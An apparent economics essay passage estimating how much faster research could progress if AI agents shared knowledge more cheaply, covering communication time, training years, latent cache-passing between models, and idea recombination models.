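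Organisations can also protect their experts' time. In Luis Garicano's 2000 model of "knowledge hierarchies", as *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) describes it, less knowledgeable workers deal with routine problems and pass the ones they can't solve to more knowledgeable "solvers". The time spent communicating limits how many workers each solver can support. Suppose each worker passes on eight problems a week, and each problem takes the expert 15 minutes. An expert with a 40-hour week can then support 20 workers. Suppose also that 10 of the 15 minutes go on explaining the problem and the answer, and the other five on thinking, which faster communication doesn't shorten. If explanation took no time, the same expert could support 60 workers.

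Garicano's model suits work such as customer support or contract drafting better than frontier research, where there may be no expert who already knows the answer. But research groups also have many problems that somebody nearby has solved before, such as a failing instrument or a statistical test that doesn't fit the data.

### How much saved time can add

Suppose that a group spends a share s of its research time on communication and 1−s on everything else. If communication becomes k times cheaper, the group can do the same work, with all the same exchanges, in (1−s) + s/k of the time. In the original time, it can therefore produce more by a factor of

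1 / ((1−s) + s/k)

With s = 0.4 and k = 1,000, the work takes 0.6004 of the original time, so output rises by a factor of 1.67. Reducing communication time further would hardly help, because even if communication took no time, the factor would be 1/(1−s), which is also 1.67 to two decimal places. The table applies the formula across the measured range.

| Who, and what counts as communication | s | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 1,000 |
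|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft developers: meetings and code review, as a share of the whole week | 0.17 | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| Developers with two hours of meetings in an eight-hour day | 0.25 | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| Central estimate | 0.40 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| Industrial chemists: scientific communication, as a share of scientific work | 0.44 | 1.28 | 1.66 | 1.78 |
| The chemists' highest group figure, as a share of the whole day | 0.61 | 1.44 | 2.22 | 2.56 |

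Most of the gain comes from the first tenfold reduction in the cost of sharing knowledge. An analyst who is unsure whether AI systems' costs are 100 or 100,000 times lower than people's can leave that question open and focus on estimating s, since raising s from 0.17 to 0.61 more than doubles the result.

The formula assumes that saved hours are as productive as existing research hours. Halbert and Ackoff, who studied time because they had no good measure of scientific productivity, warned that doubling research time may not double output. For example, chemists who stopped going to meetings might just spend the extra time waiting for the same instruments.

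It also treats all communication as overhead, although people think while they explain and read. One of Halbert and Ackoff's categories of scientific communication is "working out material", which seems to be much like research. Bergey and DeDeo found that speakers tend to pause, or say "um", before a word that is hard to predict, which suggests that they are still working out what to say. A scientist who notices a gap in the argument while writing up a result has made progress that wouldn't have come from sending the paper faster.

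Meetings may be easier to cut than reading and writing. In the Microsoft survey, the more time developers spent on communication and meetings relative to their ideal week, the less productive they rated themselves. The reverse was true for documentation and learning new technologies. These are correlations between self-reports, so they are only weak evidence about which hours are wasted.

Let f be the fraction of communication time spent on thinking that somebody would have to do anyway. If communication takes up a share s of total time, only s(1−f) of the total can shrink. When s is 0.4, the largest possible speedup is 1.67 times if f is 0 and 1.25 times if f is 0.5. It falls from 1.43 times to 1.11 times as f rises from 0.25 to 0.75.

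These figures limit the gain from saved time, but m could still be larger than that limit. The formula assumes that people keep exchanging exactly what they exchange now. Easier communication would also bring them ideas sooner, including some they would otherwise never hear about, and let them work in larger and more specialised teams.

### Years of training

Time-use studies leave out most of the time people spend on training, because they observe people who have already finished it. Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, argues that training is hard to shorten because people are born knowing very little and absorb information at a limited rate, whereas they can hand over a machine or a property deed in a moment. As the stock of knowledge grows, people therefore have to train longer or specialize more narrowly.

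Jones matched American patents from 1975 to 1999 with the birth dates of about 55,000 inventors. In 31 of 36 technological categories, inventors typically got their first patent at about 29. The average age rose by 0.66 years per decade. He measured this trend among people aged 25 to 35 to be fairly sure of catching first patents. Restricting the ages affects the average, so the trend is more informative than the figure of 29.

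A researcher who starts specialised training at 18, begins to invent at 29 and retires at 65 spends 11 of those 47 years, or 23 percent, in training. Without it, the researcher would have 47 productive years instead of 36, which is 1.31 times as many. This overstates the gain, because researchers already produce some research during those 11 years, particularly during a doctorate.

The training gain has to be calculated separately because the 23 percent is a share of a career, while s is a share of the research time within it. The two gains multiply, and 1.31 times 1.67 is about 2.2. Adding the shares to get an s of 0.63 would wrongly imply a maximum gain of 2.7. In the idea production function, saved communication time raises m, while shorter training supplies more researcher-years and so raises R. If λ is 0.5, having 1.31 times as many researchers produces only 1.14 times as many ideas.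 In the comparison between two communities of 1,000 trained members, R is the same in both, so the training gain doesn't belong in m.

Later starts can explain only a little of the long decline in research productivity. If the age at first invention had risen at Jones's rate for 80 years, it would have gone up by about five years, cutting careers from about 41 years to today's 36. That is a 13 percent loss, whereas Bloom and colleagues report a 41-fold fall in growth per unit of research effort.

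Narrower expertise may matter more. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33 over Jones's period, and inventors working alone became about 6 percent less likely per decade to switch fields between patents. Fields with more to learn have bigger teams, though their beginners aren't noticeably older. Drug patents average 2.91 inventors, while patents for amusement devices average 1.41. People seem to cope with a growing body of knowledge mostly by learning a smaller part of it and working with others who know the rest, so some of the time they save on training later goes to meetings.

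Changing research direction has become harder too. In a 2026 talk, *AI in Research & Development*, Jones presented results from Hill and colleagues showing that papers and patents tend to have less impact the further researchers move from their previous work. The penalty has grown since the 1970s. Copying a trained AI model avoids the years of study, but the factor of 1.31 measures only those years. It leaves out the benefit of having one researcher who is expert in several fields, and saving time in meetings wouldn't produce such a researcher.

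## What it costs AI systems to share knowledge

An AI system can send another system a million words in well under a second, but the receiving system still has to process them. Most of the time and computation needed to share knowledge therefore goes into writing, reading and using it. How much each of these steps takes relative to the others depends on the channel.

### Copying the model

The simplest way to pass on a trained model's skills is to copy its weights. In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs use the term "machine-tacit knowledge" for what a machine can do but can't explain, and note that copying transfers it anyway. Their example of human tacit knowledge comes from Matsushita, a Japanese company that set out in 1985 to build a home bread-making machine. A software developer, Ikuko Tanaka, spent months as a baker's apprentice to learn how he stretched and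 twisted the dough. She and the engineers then needed another year to build the movement into a machine.

Copying a model with a trillion weights takes about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, since the weights fill two terabytes at two bytes each. Running the copy costs more. According to the research group Epoch AI, developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, and each running copy needs a few dozen. Developers pay for training once, but every copy occupies its chips for as long as it runs.

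Developers routinely copy models, but copying is a poor way to share new discoveries. If an agent finds a useful trick, the trick is stored in its log, so a new copy of the weights doesn't include it. Copying also can't combine what two different models know. Its main benefit is that it replaces years of training, which m leaves out.

### Text messages

Agents mostly share new findings by writing to one another. A model reads all the tokens of a message at once but writes one token at a time, which is much slower. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, timed both steps with two very small models. One took 1,312 milliseconds to write an 80-token message, and the other took 32 milliseconds to read a 332-token prompt that included it, so writing took about 170 times as long per token. The gap is narrower on a busy server, which writes many replies in parallel. Reading and writing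 require about the same amount of arithmetic per token.

Text messages also leave out information. In *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack*, Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) gave three agents different Wikipedia articles, at least 40,000 tokens each. A fourth agent had to use their messages to answer questions such as how high the highest point is in each of the five largest US states. Depending on the model, the messages contained 85 to 91 percent of the evidence needed. If each hand-off lost a tenth of the remaining evidence, 66 percent would be left after four.

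AI agents can also give each other poor instructions. In early versions of Anthropic's research system, the lead agent sometimes gave its helpers vague tasks, such as researching the semiconductor shortage. One helper looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Early agents also distracted one another with too many updates.

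Teams of AI agents use many more tokens than single agents, almost four times as many by Anthropic's figures. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of four agents, in which a planner passed text to a critic, then a refiner, then a solver. Across nine sets of test questions, the teams wrote 1.8 to 3.9 times as many tokens as a single agent. Some of the extra tokens are each agent's own reasoning. If all the extra tokens counted as communication, it would make up about 45 to 75 percent of a team's writing. That is at least as large a share as the 40 percent of research time that people spend communicating, by the central estimate.

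### A shared record

Instead of messaging everyone, agents can write to a record that all of them can search. Storing text costs almost nothing, so the main expense is reading it.

Suppose 1,000 agents each write a 2,000-token report every day, for a total of 2 million tokens. If every agent reads every report, together they read about 2 billion tokens a day. If each agent instead runs one search a day and reads the ten reports it returns, they read 20 million, a hundredth as many.

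Whether 2 billion tokens is a lot depends on how much other work the agents do. If each agent has enough computing power to process 10 million tokens a day, reading every report takes 20 percent of that capacity, and reading the search results takes 0.2 percent. The share needed to read every report grows with the number of agents, and with 5,000 agents it would take all of each agent's capacity.

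An agent also can't take that much text into account at once. The limit is the model's context window, which held 200,000 tokens in Anthropic's 2025 system. The day's 2 million tokens of reports would fill that window ten times. The system cut off anything beyond the limit, so the lead agent saved its plan to a separate memory.

Models may also use long inputs less well than short ones. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, a small model that received text messages from another model answered 33 percent of questions correctly when the input was under 4,000 tokens, and 26 percent when it was over 8,000. But questions about longer documents may be harder, and leading models can handle much longer inputs.

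Searching avoids most of this reading, but an agent has to know what to look for. A physicist who doesn't suspect that grease matters won't search for advice about grease, and an AI agent could miss a crucial detail in the same way.

### Changing another model's weights

An agent has to reread a report each time it needs the information, unless the lesson becomes part of the model's weights. One way to do this is distillation, or training one model on another's output. According to Epoch AI, developers use distillation to make smaller models that are cheaper to run, though this takes more training. The model being trained can learn only what the other model's examples show.

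Distillation suits lessons that many agents will use often. Suppose a model turns a 2,000-token report into a million tokens of practice examples. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading or writing one, so writing the examples and training on them takes about as much arithmetic as reading 4 million tokens, or reading the report 2,000 times. If 1,000 agents share the updated weights, training takes less arithmetic once each agent would otherwise have read the report more than twice.

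The other way is to combine what several copies have learned. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, considers this a decisive advantage of digital minds. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) explains that thousands of identical copies can study different data and then average the changes to their weights. In an interview excerpt, *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* (CEOInterviews), he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits this way. At the 39 bits per second of ordinary speech, a person would have to talk nonstop for about 800 years to convey as much. The summary of his 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol describes digital systems as "millions of times more efficient than us" at sharing information.

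These figures measure bits sent, which can greatly exceed the knowledge passed on. Suppose each copy has studied a million tokens of new text. With a vocabulary of 131,000 tokens, each token takes 17 bits, so the text contains at most 17 million bits. The copy's weight changes follow from that text and from weights the other copies already have, so they can't contain more new information than the text. The copies could instead send one another the text, about two megabytes per copy. Averaging mainly saves them the computing needed to learn from each other's text.

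Averaging can also dilute a rare discovery. If one copy in 1,000 learns a trick and the other copies' changes are unrelated, the average includes only a thousandth of that copy's change. Averaging works well in training, where developers already use it to combine the copies' changes after every small step. The agent teams described here don't use it to share what they learn while working. Their weights stay fixed, and they exchange text or internal states instead.

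### Passing internal states

Patel expects AI systems to communicate through their internal states, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". Researchers have built several versions of this kind of communication with small, openly available models.

As a language model reads, each of its layers calculates a key and a value, two lists of numbers, for every token. The model stores these in its KV cache, a working memory that saves it from reprocessing earlier tokens each time it writes a new one. When agents exchange text, the sender has to turn this memory into words, and the receiver has to build its own memory from them. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) compares three things an agent could send instead. Embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the model, carry the least information. Hidden states, taken from partway through the model, include some of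 its intermediate reasoning, and the full KV cache carries the most information.

LatentMAS, the method that Zou and colleagues developed, passes on the full cache:

1. The first agent reads the question and its instructions, which fills its KV cache.
2. It then reasons without words. A model normally converts the output of its last layer into a token and feeds that token back in. LatentMAS multiplies the output by a fixed matrix that turns it into a suitable input, feeds it straight back, and repeats this up to 80 times.
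3. The system copies the cache, including these wordless steps, and puts it in front of the second agent's own cache.
4. The second agent continues from there, and later agents do the same. Only the last one writes its answer in words.

The method needs no extra training, but all the agents must be copies of the same model. The table shows the results for a model with 8 billion weights on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition.

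| Method | Correct answers | Time per run | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 50.0% | 421 seconds | 12,891 |
| Four agents exchanging text | 53.3% | 2,808 seconds | 38,596 |
| Four agents using LatentMAS | 56.7% | 688 seconds | 8,953 |

The test has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. Across all the tests in which agents worked in sequence, LatentMAS was on average four times as fast as text and 2.8 percent more accurate. Zou and colleagues also calculate that wordless reasoning could be 377 times as efficient as text for this model. That figure assumes the text must express the model's internal numbers without any loss, but the next agent may not need most of that information. The fourfold speedup isn't all due to communication, because LatentMAS also replaces much of each agent's written reasoning.

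Teams that exchange more messages may gain more from communicating through internal states instead of text. In *Recursive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that did this were 1.2 times as fast as a text-based team after one round of collaboration and 2.4 times as fast after three. The text-based team had to write everything out again in each round.

These gains don't prove that the receiving agent uses what the sender worked out. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by giving the receiver a cache from a different question. On mathematics and science questions that the receiver could solve alone, the swap changed average accuracy by about 1.5 points at most. They then tested questions that depended on facts only the sender had seen. With the right cache, an 8-billion-weight model answered every question correctly, compared with about 24 percent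 when the cache contained irrelevant facts. These results fit Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's proof that messages can't add information when all the copies have the same evidence. Researchers usually know different things, so their situation is more like the second test.

Even identical copies of a model can lose information when they share it, although Patel's description would suggest that perfect transfer is automatic. Cheng and colleagues found that agents using a model called Mistral-Nemo answered 84 to 86 percent of these questions correctly from the sender's cache, but almost all of them when the facts were written in the prompt.

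Sharing between different models is harder. Fu and colleagues trained a converter that blends one model's cache into another's. On a test of general knowledge, models using the converter scored 42.9 percent and took 445 milliseconds, compared with 41.0 percent and 1,596 milliseconds for models exchanging text. But each pair of models needs its own converter. Cheng and colleagues tested a released converter on facts that only the sending model had seen, and detected no transfer. This was a new kind of task for the converter, because the training method has both models read the same text.

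Internal states also take up far more space than words. An 8-billion-weight model needs 144 kibibytes per token to cache them, so a 2,000-token report takes about 295 megabytes, compared with roughly 10 kilobytes as text. A fast link inside a server can send that in under a millisecond, but the receiver has to keep it in memory. The caches for the community's 1,000 daily reports would fill almost four chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Identical copies could share these caches and avoid processing the same reports 1,000 times. But if they kept all the reports in context, the model would still have to compare every new token with 2 million earlier ones.

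### Sending only what the reader needs

Because of this problem, Rossi and colleagues developed CacheBack, which sends only part of the cache. When three agents sent everything they had read, an 8-billion-weight receiver never had enough room left to write its answer. With CacheBack, the receiver first sends its question. The system then measures how strongly the question's words draw the model's attention to each position in the sender's cache, and sends the highest-scoring positions.

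With a quarter of the positions, the receiver answered 55.3 percent of questions correctly, compared with 40.7 percent using text. The median time fell from 612 to 192 seconds, including waiting while 50 tasks ran at once. Across four families of models, CacheBack was 1.3 to 8 times as fast as text from a model of the same size. These are the best results from several compression settings on only 50 questions, so they probably overstate the typical gain.

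The selection has to match what the reader needs. When Rossi and colleagues kept a sixteenth of the positions but selected them using an unrelated question instead of the real one, the share of evidence that got through fell from 91 to 65 percent, and correct answers fell from 46 to 23 percent.

Patel's caveat in *What fully automated firms will look like* is that having to compress messages into discrete symbols might help AI systems pick out what matters. He compares this to leaders who have to make people keep things simple, and adds that the symbols needn't be ordinary language. The CacheBack results support him in part, since sending everything was unworkable. But the text messages were much more compressed than CacheBack's and left out more of the evidence. In a chain of four agents, compressing further by keeping 1 position in 128 instead of 1 in 16 saved 22 seconds but lowered accuracy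 from 44.7 to 32.7 percent.

These tests measure whether facts reach the reader, not whether writing a summary gives the sender new ideas, which is the benefit Patel has in mind. Another advantage of text for research is that people and later models can read it, while a cache works only with a compatible model.

### How the costs compare with people's

The table compares the costs of sharing knowledge for people and for AI systems. It assumes that a token is three-quarters of a word and that people read four words a second.

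| Cost | People | AI systems | AI advantage | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on trained skills | About 11 years of training | 27 minutes to copy two terabytes | About 200,000 times faster | Calculated from an assumed file size and connection |
| Producing a message | 3.3 words a second in speech | 46 words a second | 14 times faster | Measured, but with a very small model |
| Reading a message | 4 words a second | 7,800 words a second | About 2,000 times faster | AI speed measured with a very small model; human speed assumed |
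| Evidence lost in one hand-off | No comparable figure | 9–15% with text, 4–9% with CacheBack | Unknown | Measured for AI only |
| Passing on hands-on know-how | About a year for the sapphire method | Minutes, if the log contains it | Possibly thousands of times faster | Guess from one human case |
| Delay before others use a result | Up to about three years | Possibly one search | Unknown | Guess; citation gaps overstate the human delay |
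| Share of effort spent on communication | About 40%, with a range of 17–60% | Anywhere from 0.2% to 75% | Unknown | Human range measured; AI range from an invented example and an upper limit |

These speed ratios are not direct estimates of k, the factor by which communication time falls. Language models do much of their reasoning by writing tokens, so a model that writes messages 14 times as fast as people speak also reasons faster. The comparison between the two communities holds thinking speed equal, which removes the models' advantage in writing. Their advantage in reading mostly remains. People read about 1.2 times as fast as they speak, while the small models read 170 times as fast as they write, a ratio about 140 times as large.

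Suppose people spend half their communication time producing messages and half taking them in. If only the second half becomes 140 times faster, communication overall becomes about twice as fast (k is about 2). If communication takes up 40 percent of research time, the time saved would raise output by 25 percent.

Agents could also save most of the writing time by sharing the logs they already produce. If these logs were ten times as long as the messages they replaced, k would be about 28 and the gain would be 63 percent. This estimate measures time and assumes that only one request runs at a time. Reading a token takes about as much computation as writing one, so if computing power limits the agents, reading logs ten times as long would use more computing power than it saved. In that case, agents would gain from sharing logs only if they could search them and read just the few parts they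 needed.

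## How many more combinations of ideas come within reach

Besides saving time, easier sharing between AI systems could bring together ideas that would otherwise have stayed apart. After the Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit in 1990, scientists used deconvolution algorithms to correct the blur caused by a flaw in its main mirror. The algorithms worked so well that people in medicine later adopted them. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, give this as an example of progress that joins very different fields. Combining existing ideas is a large part of invention. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, cites a study of US patents in which the share based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from 50 percent in the 1800s to more than 75 percent in recent decades.

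Suppose a field has 10,000 ideas and 100 specialists, each of whom knows 100 ideas that none of the others know. The ideas form about 50 million pairs (10,000 × 9,999 / 2). Each specialist knows both ideas in 4,950 of those pairs (100 × 99 / 2), which comes to 495,000 pairs for the whole group, or about 1 percent of the total. The specialists can reach the other 99 percent only by communicating. If everyone could use every idea, 101 times as many pairs would be within reach.

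Real researchers read and talk, so they already reach some of that 99 percent. Nobody has measured what share of all pairs they reach today, but if it is a tenth, perfect sharing would multiply the number of pairs within reach by 10.

### Most pairs are worthless

The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of ideas. If the 10,000 ideas became 20,000, the number of pairs would quadruple to about 200 million, and the number of larger combinations would grow even faster. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models an economy in which researchers create new ideas by crossing old ones, much as an agricultural research station breeds new plant varieties, and the new ideas become material for further crosses. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate possible ideas than by our ability to process them into usable form.

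In the example, this limit constrains the group even without any sharing. If each specialist can test 50 pairs a year, the group tests 5,000 a year and needs 99 years to test all the pairs in which one member already knows both ideas. If sharing put every pair within reach, the group would still test 5,000 a year, and testing them all would take about 10,000 years.

Most of those tests would fail. When Paul Romer presented calculations like these in an early seminar, the economist George Akerlof is said to have replied that most combinations were surely "like chicken ice cream". If the specialists can't tell good pairs from bad ones without testing them, they do no better choosing from 50 million pairs than from 495,000, so m is 1.

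A wider choice helps only if researchers can judge pairs in advance. Suppose they rank the pairs and test the most promising. A specialist working alone tests the best 50 of 4,950, or about the top 1 percent. If the group can test any pair, it tests the top 0.01 percent. How much better those pairs are depends on how value is distributed. The best pairs are only moderately better than the good ones in a thin-tailed distribution, such as the exponential, but in a fat-tailed one, such as the Pareto, a few pairs are worth far more than the rest.

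The table shows the average value of the pairs tested in the first year, scaled so that the average value of all pairs is 1. In the fat-tailed row, the share of pairs worth more than x is assumed to be proportional to 1/x³.

| How well researchers judge pairs | Specialists alone | A tenth of pairs within reach | All pairs within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Slightly (they foresee a tenth of a pair's advantage over the average), thin tail | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
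| Perfectly, thin tail | 5.6 | 7.9 | 10.2 |
| Perfectly, fat tail | 4.6 | 10.0 | 21.5 |

Even with perfect judgement and a fat tail, a hundredfold increase in pairs multiplies the value of the group's work by less than five. If the group starts with a tenth of the pairs, which may be closer to the position today, the gain is 2.2 times with a fat tail and 1.3 times with a thin one. With slight judgement and a thin tail, it is about 14 percent. If ideas are weighted by value, these gains are estimates of m from wider choice alone.

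Jones offers some evidence that a thin tail is more realistic. If the tail is fat, each valuable new idea is a large improvement, so a constant flow is enough for steady growth, but if it is thin, improvements are small and steady growth needs an ever larger flow. The yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have all risen substantially, as we would expect if the tail is thin. This evidence is indirect, since people may also patent and publish more for unrelated reasons, but it favours the smaller gains.

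The gain can increase over time, because isolated specialists use up their best pairs sooner. With perfect judgement, a thin tail and no new ideas, the pairs that the fully connected group tested in the tenth year would be worth about three times those that isolated specialists tested. New ideas would narrow the gap by giving the isolated specialists new pairs to test.

### A model of access, search and teams

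Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, build similar steps into an equation for idea production, which makes it possible to ask whether the gains would last. Their model works as follows:

1. **Access.** Out of a stock of A ideas, each researcher can use A^φ, where φ is between 0 and 1. This includes ideas that the researcher can look up when needed. If A is 10,000 and φ is 0.5, each researcher can use 100 ideas, like the specialists in the example.
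2. **Combinations.** A researcher can combine any number of these ideas, so each idea is either in a combination or out of it. That gives 2^(A^φ) combinations, which Agrawal and colleagues call Z. With 100 ideas, Z is about 10^30.
3. **Discovery.** Each researcher makes β(Z^θ − 1)/θ discoveries per period. β is a scale factor, and θ, which runs from 0 to 1, describes how well researchers can search the combinations for valuable ones. When θ is 0, the formula becomes β ln Z, which is proportional to the number of ideas the researcher can use.
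4. **Research effort.** Multiplying by R^λ gives the total for all researchers, allowing for some duplication.

A θ of zero describes something like a cook who starts from a recipe that works and changes one ingredient at a time, so doubling the number of ingredients doubles the number of changes to try. With a higher θ, the cook can search a larger share of the possible recipes.

The benefit of wider access depends heavily on θ. Doubling a researcher's access from 100 ideas to 200 doubles discoveries when θ is 0, but increases them 33-fold when θ is 0.05. The value 0.05 isn't based on data, but the comparison shows why people can expect very different results from the same increase in access.

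Larger teams also have more ideas to combine. In the model, a team's coordinator must have a relationship with every member, and η is the probability that the coordinator has one with any given researcher. The average team contains a fraction η/(1+η) of all researchers, so with 100 researchers, raising η from 0.1 to 0.5 increases average team size from 9 to 33. Two specialists with 100 ideas each can use 200 if they work together. When θ is 0, they make the same number of discoveries together as apart, so larger teams add nothing. When θ is 0.05, they make 16.5 times as many together as apart.

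These results assume that team members know different things and that teams don't repeat one another's discoveries. Agrawal and colleagues also give a version that relaxes both assumptions. In that version, when θ is 0, making teams easier to form raises output only if the gain from less duplication between teams exceeds the loss from more overlap in knowledge within them.

### Which gains would last

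Cheaper sharing most directly affects access and team formation. The table shows what follows for growth when research effort grows on its own.

| Parameter | What it describes | Does cheaper sharing change it? | Long-run effect of an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ | How fast access grows with the stock of ideas | Possibly | Higher growth rate |
| η | Ease of forming teams | Yes | No change in the growth rate |
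| θ | Skill at searching combinations | Not directly | No change in the growth rate, because θ falls back to 0 |
| β | Discoveries from a given search | Not directly | Level effect |

The last two rows of the table depend on whether θ declines towards zero as knowledge grows. Agrawal and colleagues assume that it does, because the number of combinations eventually becomes too large for any search technology. Their equation then becomes the idea production function, with δ equal to β ln 2. If θ stayed even slightly above zero, growth would eventually accelerate without limit. Jones observes that the assumption is there to prevent this, so the model provides no independent evidence that growth will stay bounded.

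Only φ has a growth effect. Long-run growth is λn/(1−φ), so if λ is 1 and research effort grows by 1 percent a year, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.75 doubles growth from 2 to 4 percent. But wider access doesn't necessarily mean a higher φ. With 10,000 ideas, a researcher's access could rise from 100 ideas to 1,000 either because φ rises to 0.75 or because a better search tool multiplies access by ten and leaves φ at 0.5. Once there are a million ideas, the researcher with the higher φ can use about 32,000 of them, while the one with the search tool can use 10,000. To raise φ, a tool has to become more useful as knowledge grows.

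A searchable record shared by AI agents might do that, since an agent can look up any entry however long the record gets. It still has to know what to look for, which may become harder as the record grows. There is also reason to doubt the growth effect itself. Once θ has reached zero, limited access is the only thing in the model that makes growth hard to sustain. φ must lie between 0 and 1, but estimates from US growth put it at about −2.1. If good combinations are also running out, progress would get harder even for researchers with perfect access. It is therefore safer to treat easier sharing as a one-off increase in m.

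### Summaries that filter out too much

A person who gains access to 50 million pairs can't read about them all, so an AI system may have to condense the material first. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, model research as two stages. AI refines the existing stock of knowledge, and human brains combine what is left into new ideas. A researcher who receives too little has few ideas to build on, while one who receives too much is overloaded. Productivity therefore peaks at some intermediate amount. If x is the amount received as a multiple of that ideal, productivity as a share of its peak is

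exp(−b (ln x)²)

where b measures how sharply productivity drops on either side. With b = 1, a researcher receiving four times the ideal amount works at 15 percent of peak productivity. Halving the amount raises this to 62 percent. But if the researcher was already receiving the ideal amount, halving it lowers productivity from 100 percent to the same 62.

Over a certain range below the ideal amount, faster AI progress makes researchers less productive, because the useful knowledge lost to filtering outweighs the effort saved. Mi and colleagues call this the "AI trap". Their example of knowledge that a specialised tool might discard is a groove pattern designed for space shuttle runways that later made highways safer. Even in the trap, long-run growth in the model rises in proportion to the speed of AI progress, but society has to put a larger share of its workers into research to achieve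 it.

The result depends on the assumption that better AI always passes on less. In the model, the amount a researcher receives equals the stock of knowledge divided by the level of AI technology. Doubling that level halves the amount, even for a researcher who could use more, and doesn't improve the selection. Real filters vary in how well they select. In the CacheBack tests, much more of the evidence got through when the system selected material using the reader's question than when it used an unrelated one.

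Research often resembles the test with the unrelated question, because whoever writes a summary doesn't know what readers will need in ten years. A summary of the Moscow sapphire work could easily have left out the grease. Readers could recover such details if the originals stayed searchable, but only if something prompted them to look. The risk Mi and colleagues describe is therefore greatest when a summary replaces the original.

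### Whether automated research would avoid distant fields

Easier sharing lets researchers combine more distant ideas, but they may still choose to combine close ones. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, firms choose how far apart the ideas they combine are. Combinations of distant ideas are less likely to work but more valuable when they do.

In the March 2026 version of the paper, the best distance falls to zero when AI does all the research. This follows almost directly from the paper's formula for how much AI helps with distant combinations, which multiplies three terms. One of them is (1−α)^(1−κ), where α is the share of research tasks that AI performs and κ is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 1, this term is zero, so AI gives no help, however capable it is. With κ = 0.7, for example, AI helps most when it performs 70 percent of tasks, and less than half as much when it performs 99 percent.

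The paper justifies this formula by arguing that AI tends to favour well-explored fields with plenty of data, and that firms using similar tools may converge on the same ideas. These are plausible reasons for some decline, but they don't imply that research without people would be unable to combine distant ideas.

The revised version of October 2026 drops the formula and, with it, the fall to zero. More automation now always makes distant combinations easier. In the main simulation, the distance firms choose still peaks when AI performs about 80 percent of tasks and then declines, but now because of competition. A distant discovery creates opportunities for everyone, and cheaper research attracts more rivals to pursue them. The innovator's product is then likely to become obsolete sooner, so firms choose safer combinations that are closer together. Even so, knowledge can keep growing faster,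 because discoveries become more frequent.

This result also depends on its assumptions. In a simulation with larger gains from distant discoveries and less crowding among researchers, distance peaks when AI performs only about 25 percent of tasks, and knowledge growth peaks at about 70 percent. In the paper's robustness checks, the decline in distance disappears if distant discoveries create no extra opportunities for rivals, or if crowding is severe enough that new entrants add little. The numbers are illustrative, not fitted to data.

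The revised model describes what firms find profitable, not what AI researchers could discover. Its mechanism would be weaker inside a single company whose AI copies share everything, because the company itself would profit from many of the follow-up discoveries. The model also gives little reason to lower m when comparing the two communities, since they have the same rules on patents and secrecy. But faster discovery could still make distant work less profitable in the community where sharing is easier.

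### Knowledge without discoveries

Large language models offer an unusual test of what access to ideas can do on its own. In the example, replacing 100 specialists with one mind that knows all 10,000 ideas raises the share of pairs of ideas held in a single mind from 1 percent to 100 percent. Training a model on much of the internet has a similar effect. In *Questions about the Future of AI*, from March 2025, Dwarkesh Patel asked why such models had not, as far as he knew, made a single new discovery. He argued that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised so much would notice all kinds of new connections.

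The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people also miss connections between things they know. Many people never notice that "vacation" comes from vacating the cities. To notice a connection, a person has to have both ideas in mind at once, and there are too many pairs to try them all. Patel answered that people do find connections between fields, even though they know far less than the models.

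Arithmetic supports Alexander's point about the number of pairs. If an AI agent spends 1,000 tokens considering each pair and can process 10 million tokens a day, a hundred agents would get through the example's 50 million pairs in 50 days. With 10 million ideas instead of 10,000, there would be a million times as many pairs, and the same agents would need about 137,000 years. Even a model that has memorised everything therefore needs to be good at judging which pairs deserve attention. But this doesn't resolve Patel's objection, because people face the same problem and still find some connections.

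Another commentator, Eric Schmidt (not Google's former chief executive), replied that smart, widely read people had already found the easy connections. Patel thought this implausible because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the amount of knowledge. He is probably right that nobody has examined most pairs. But his argument counts all pairs, including ones like chicken ice cream, so it can't show how many of the unexamined pairs are valuable or how easily a reader could recognise the valuable ones.

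Patel suggested that creativity may be much the same as learning efficiently from few examples, which models did badly. In the terms of Agrawal and colleagues, the models of 2025 had very wide access but a low θ. If so, giving researchers access to everything would achieve little unless they were also good at choosing what to combine.

Since then, AI systems have made major discoveries in mathematics. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Earlier that year, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, in three or more dimensions.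 Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

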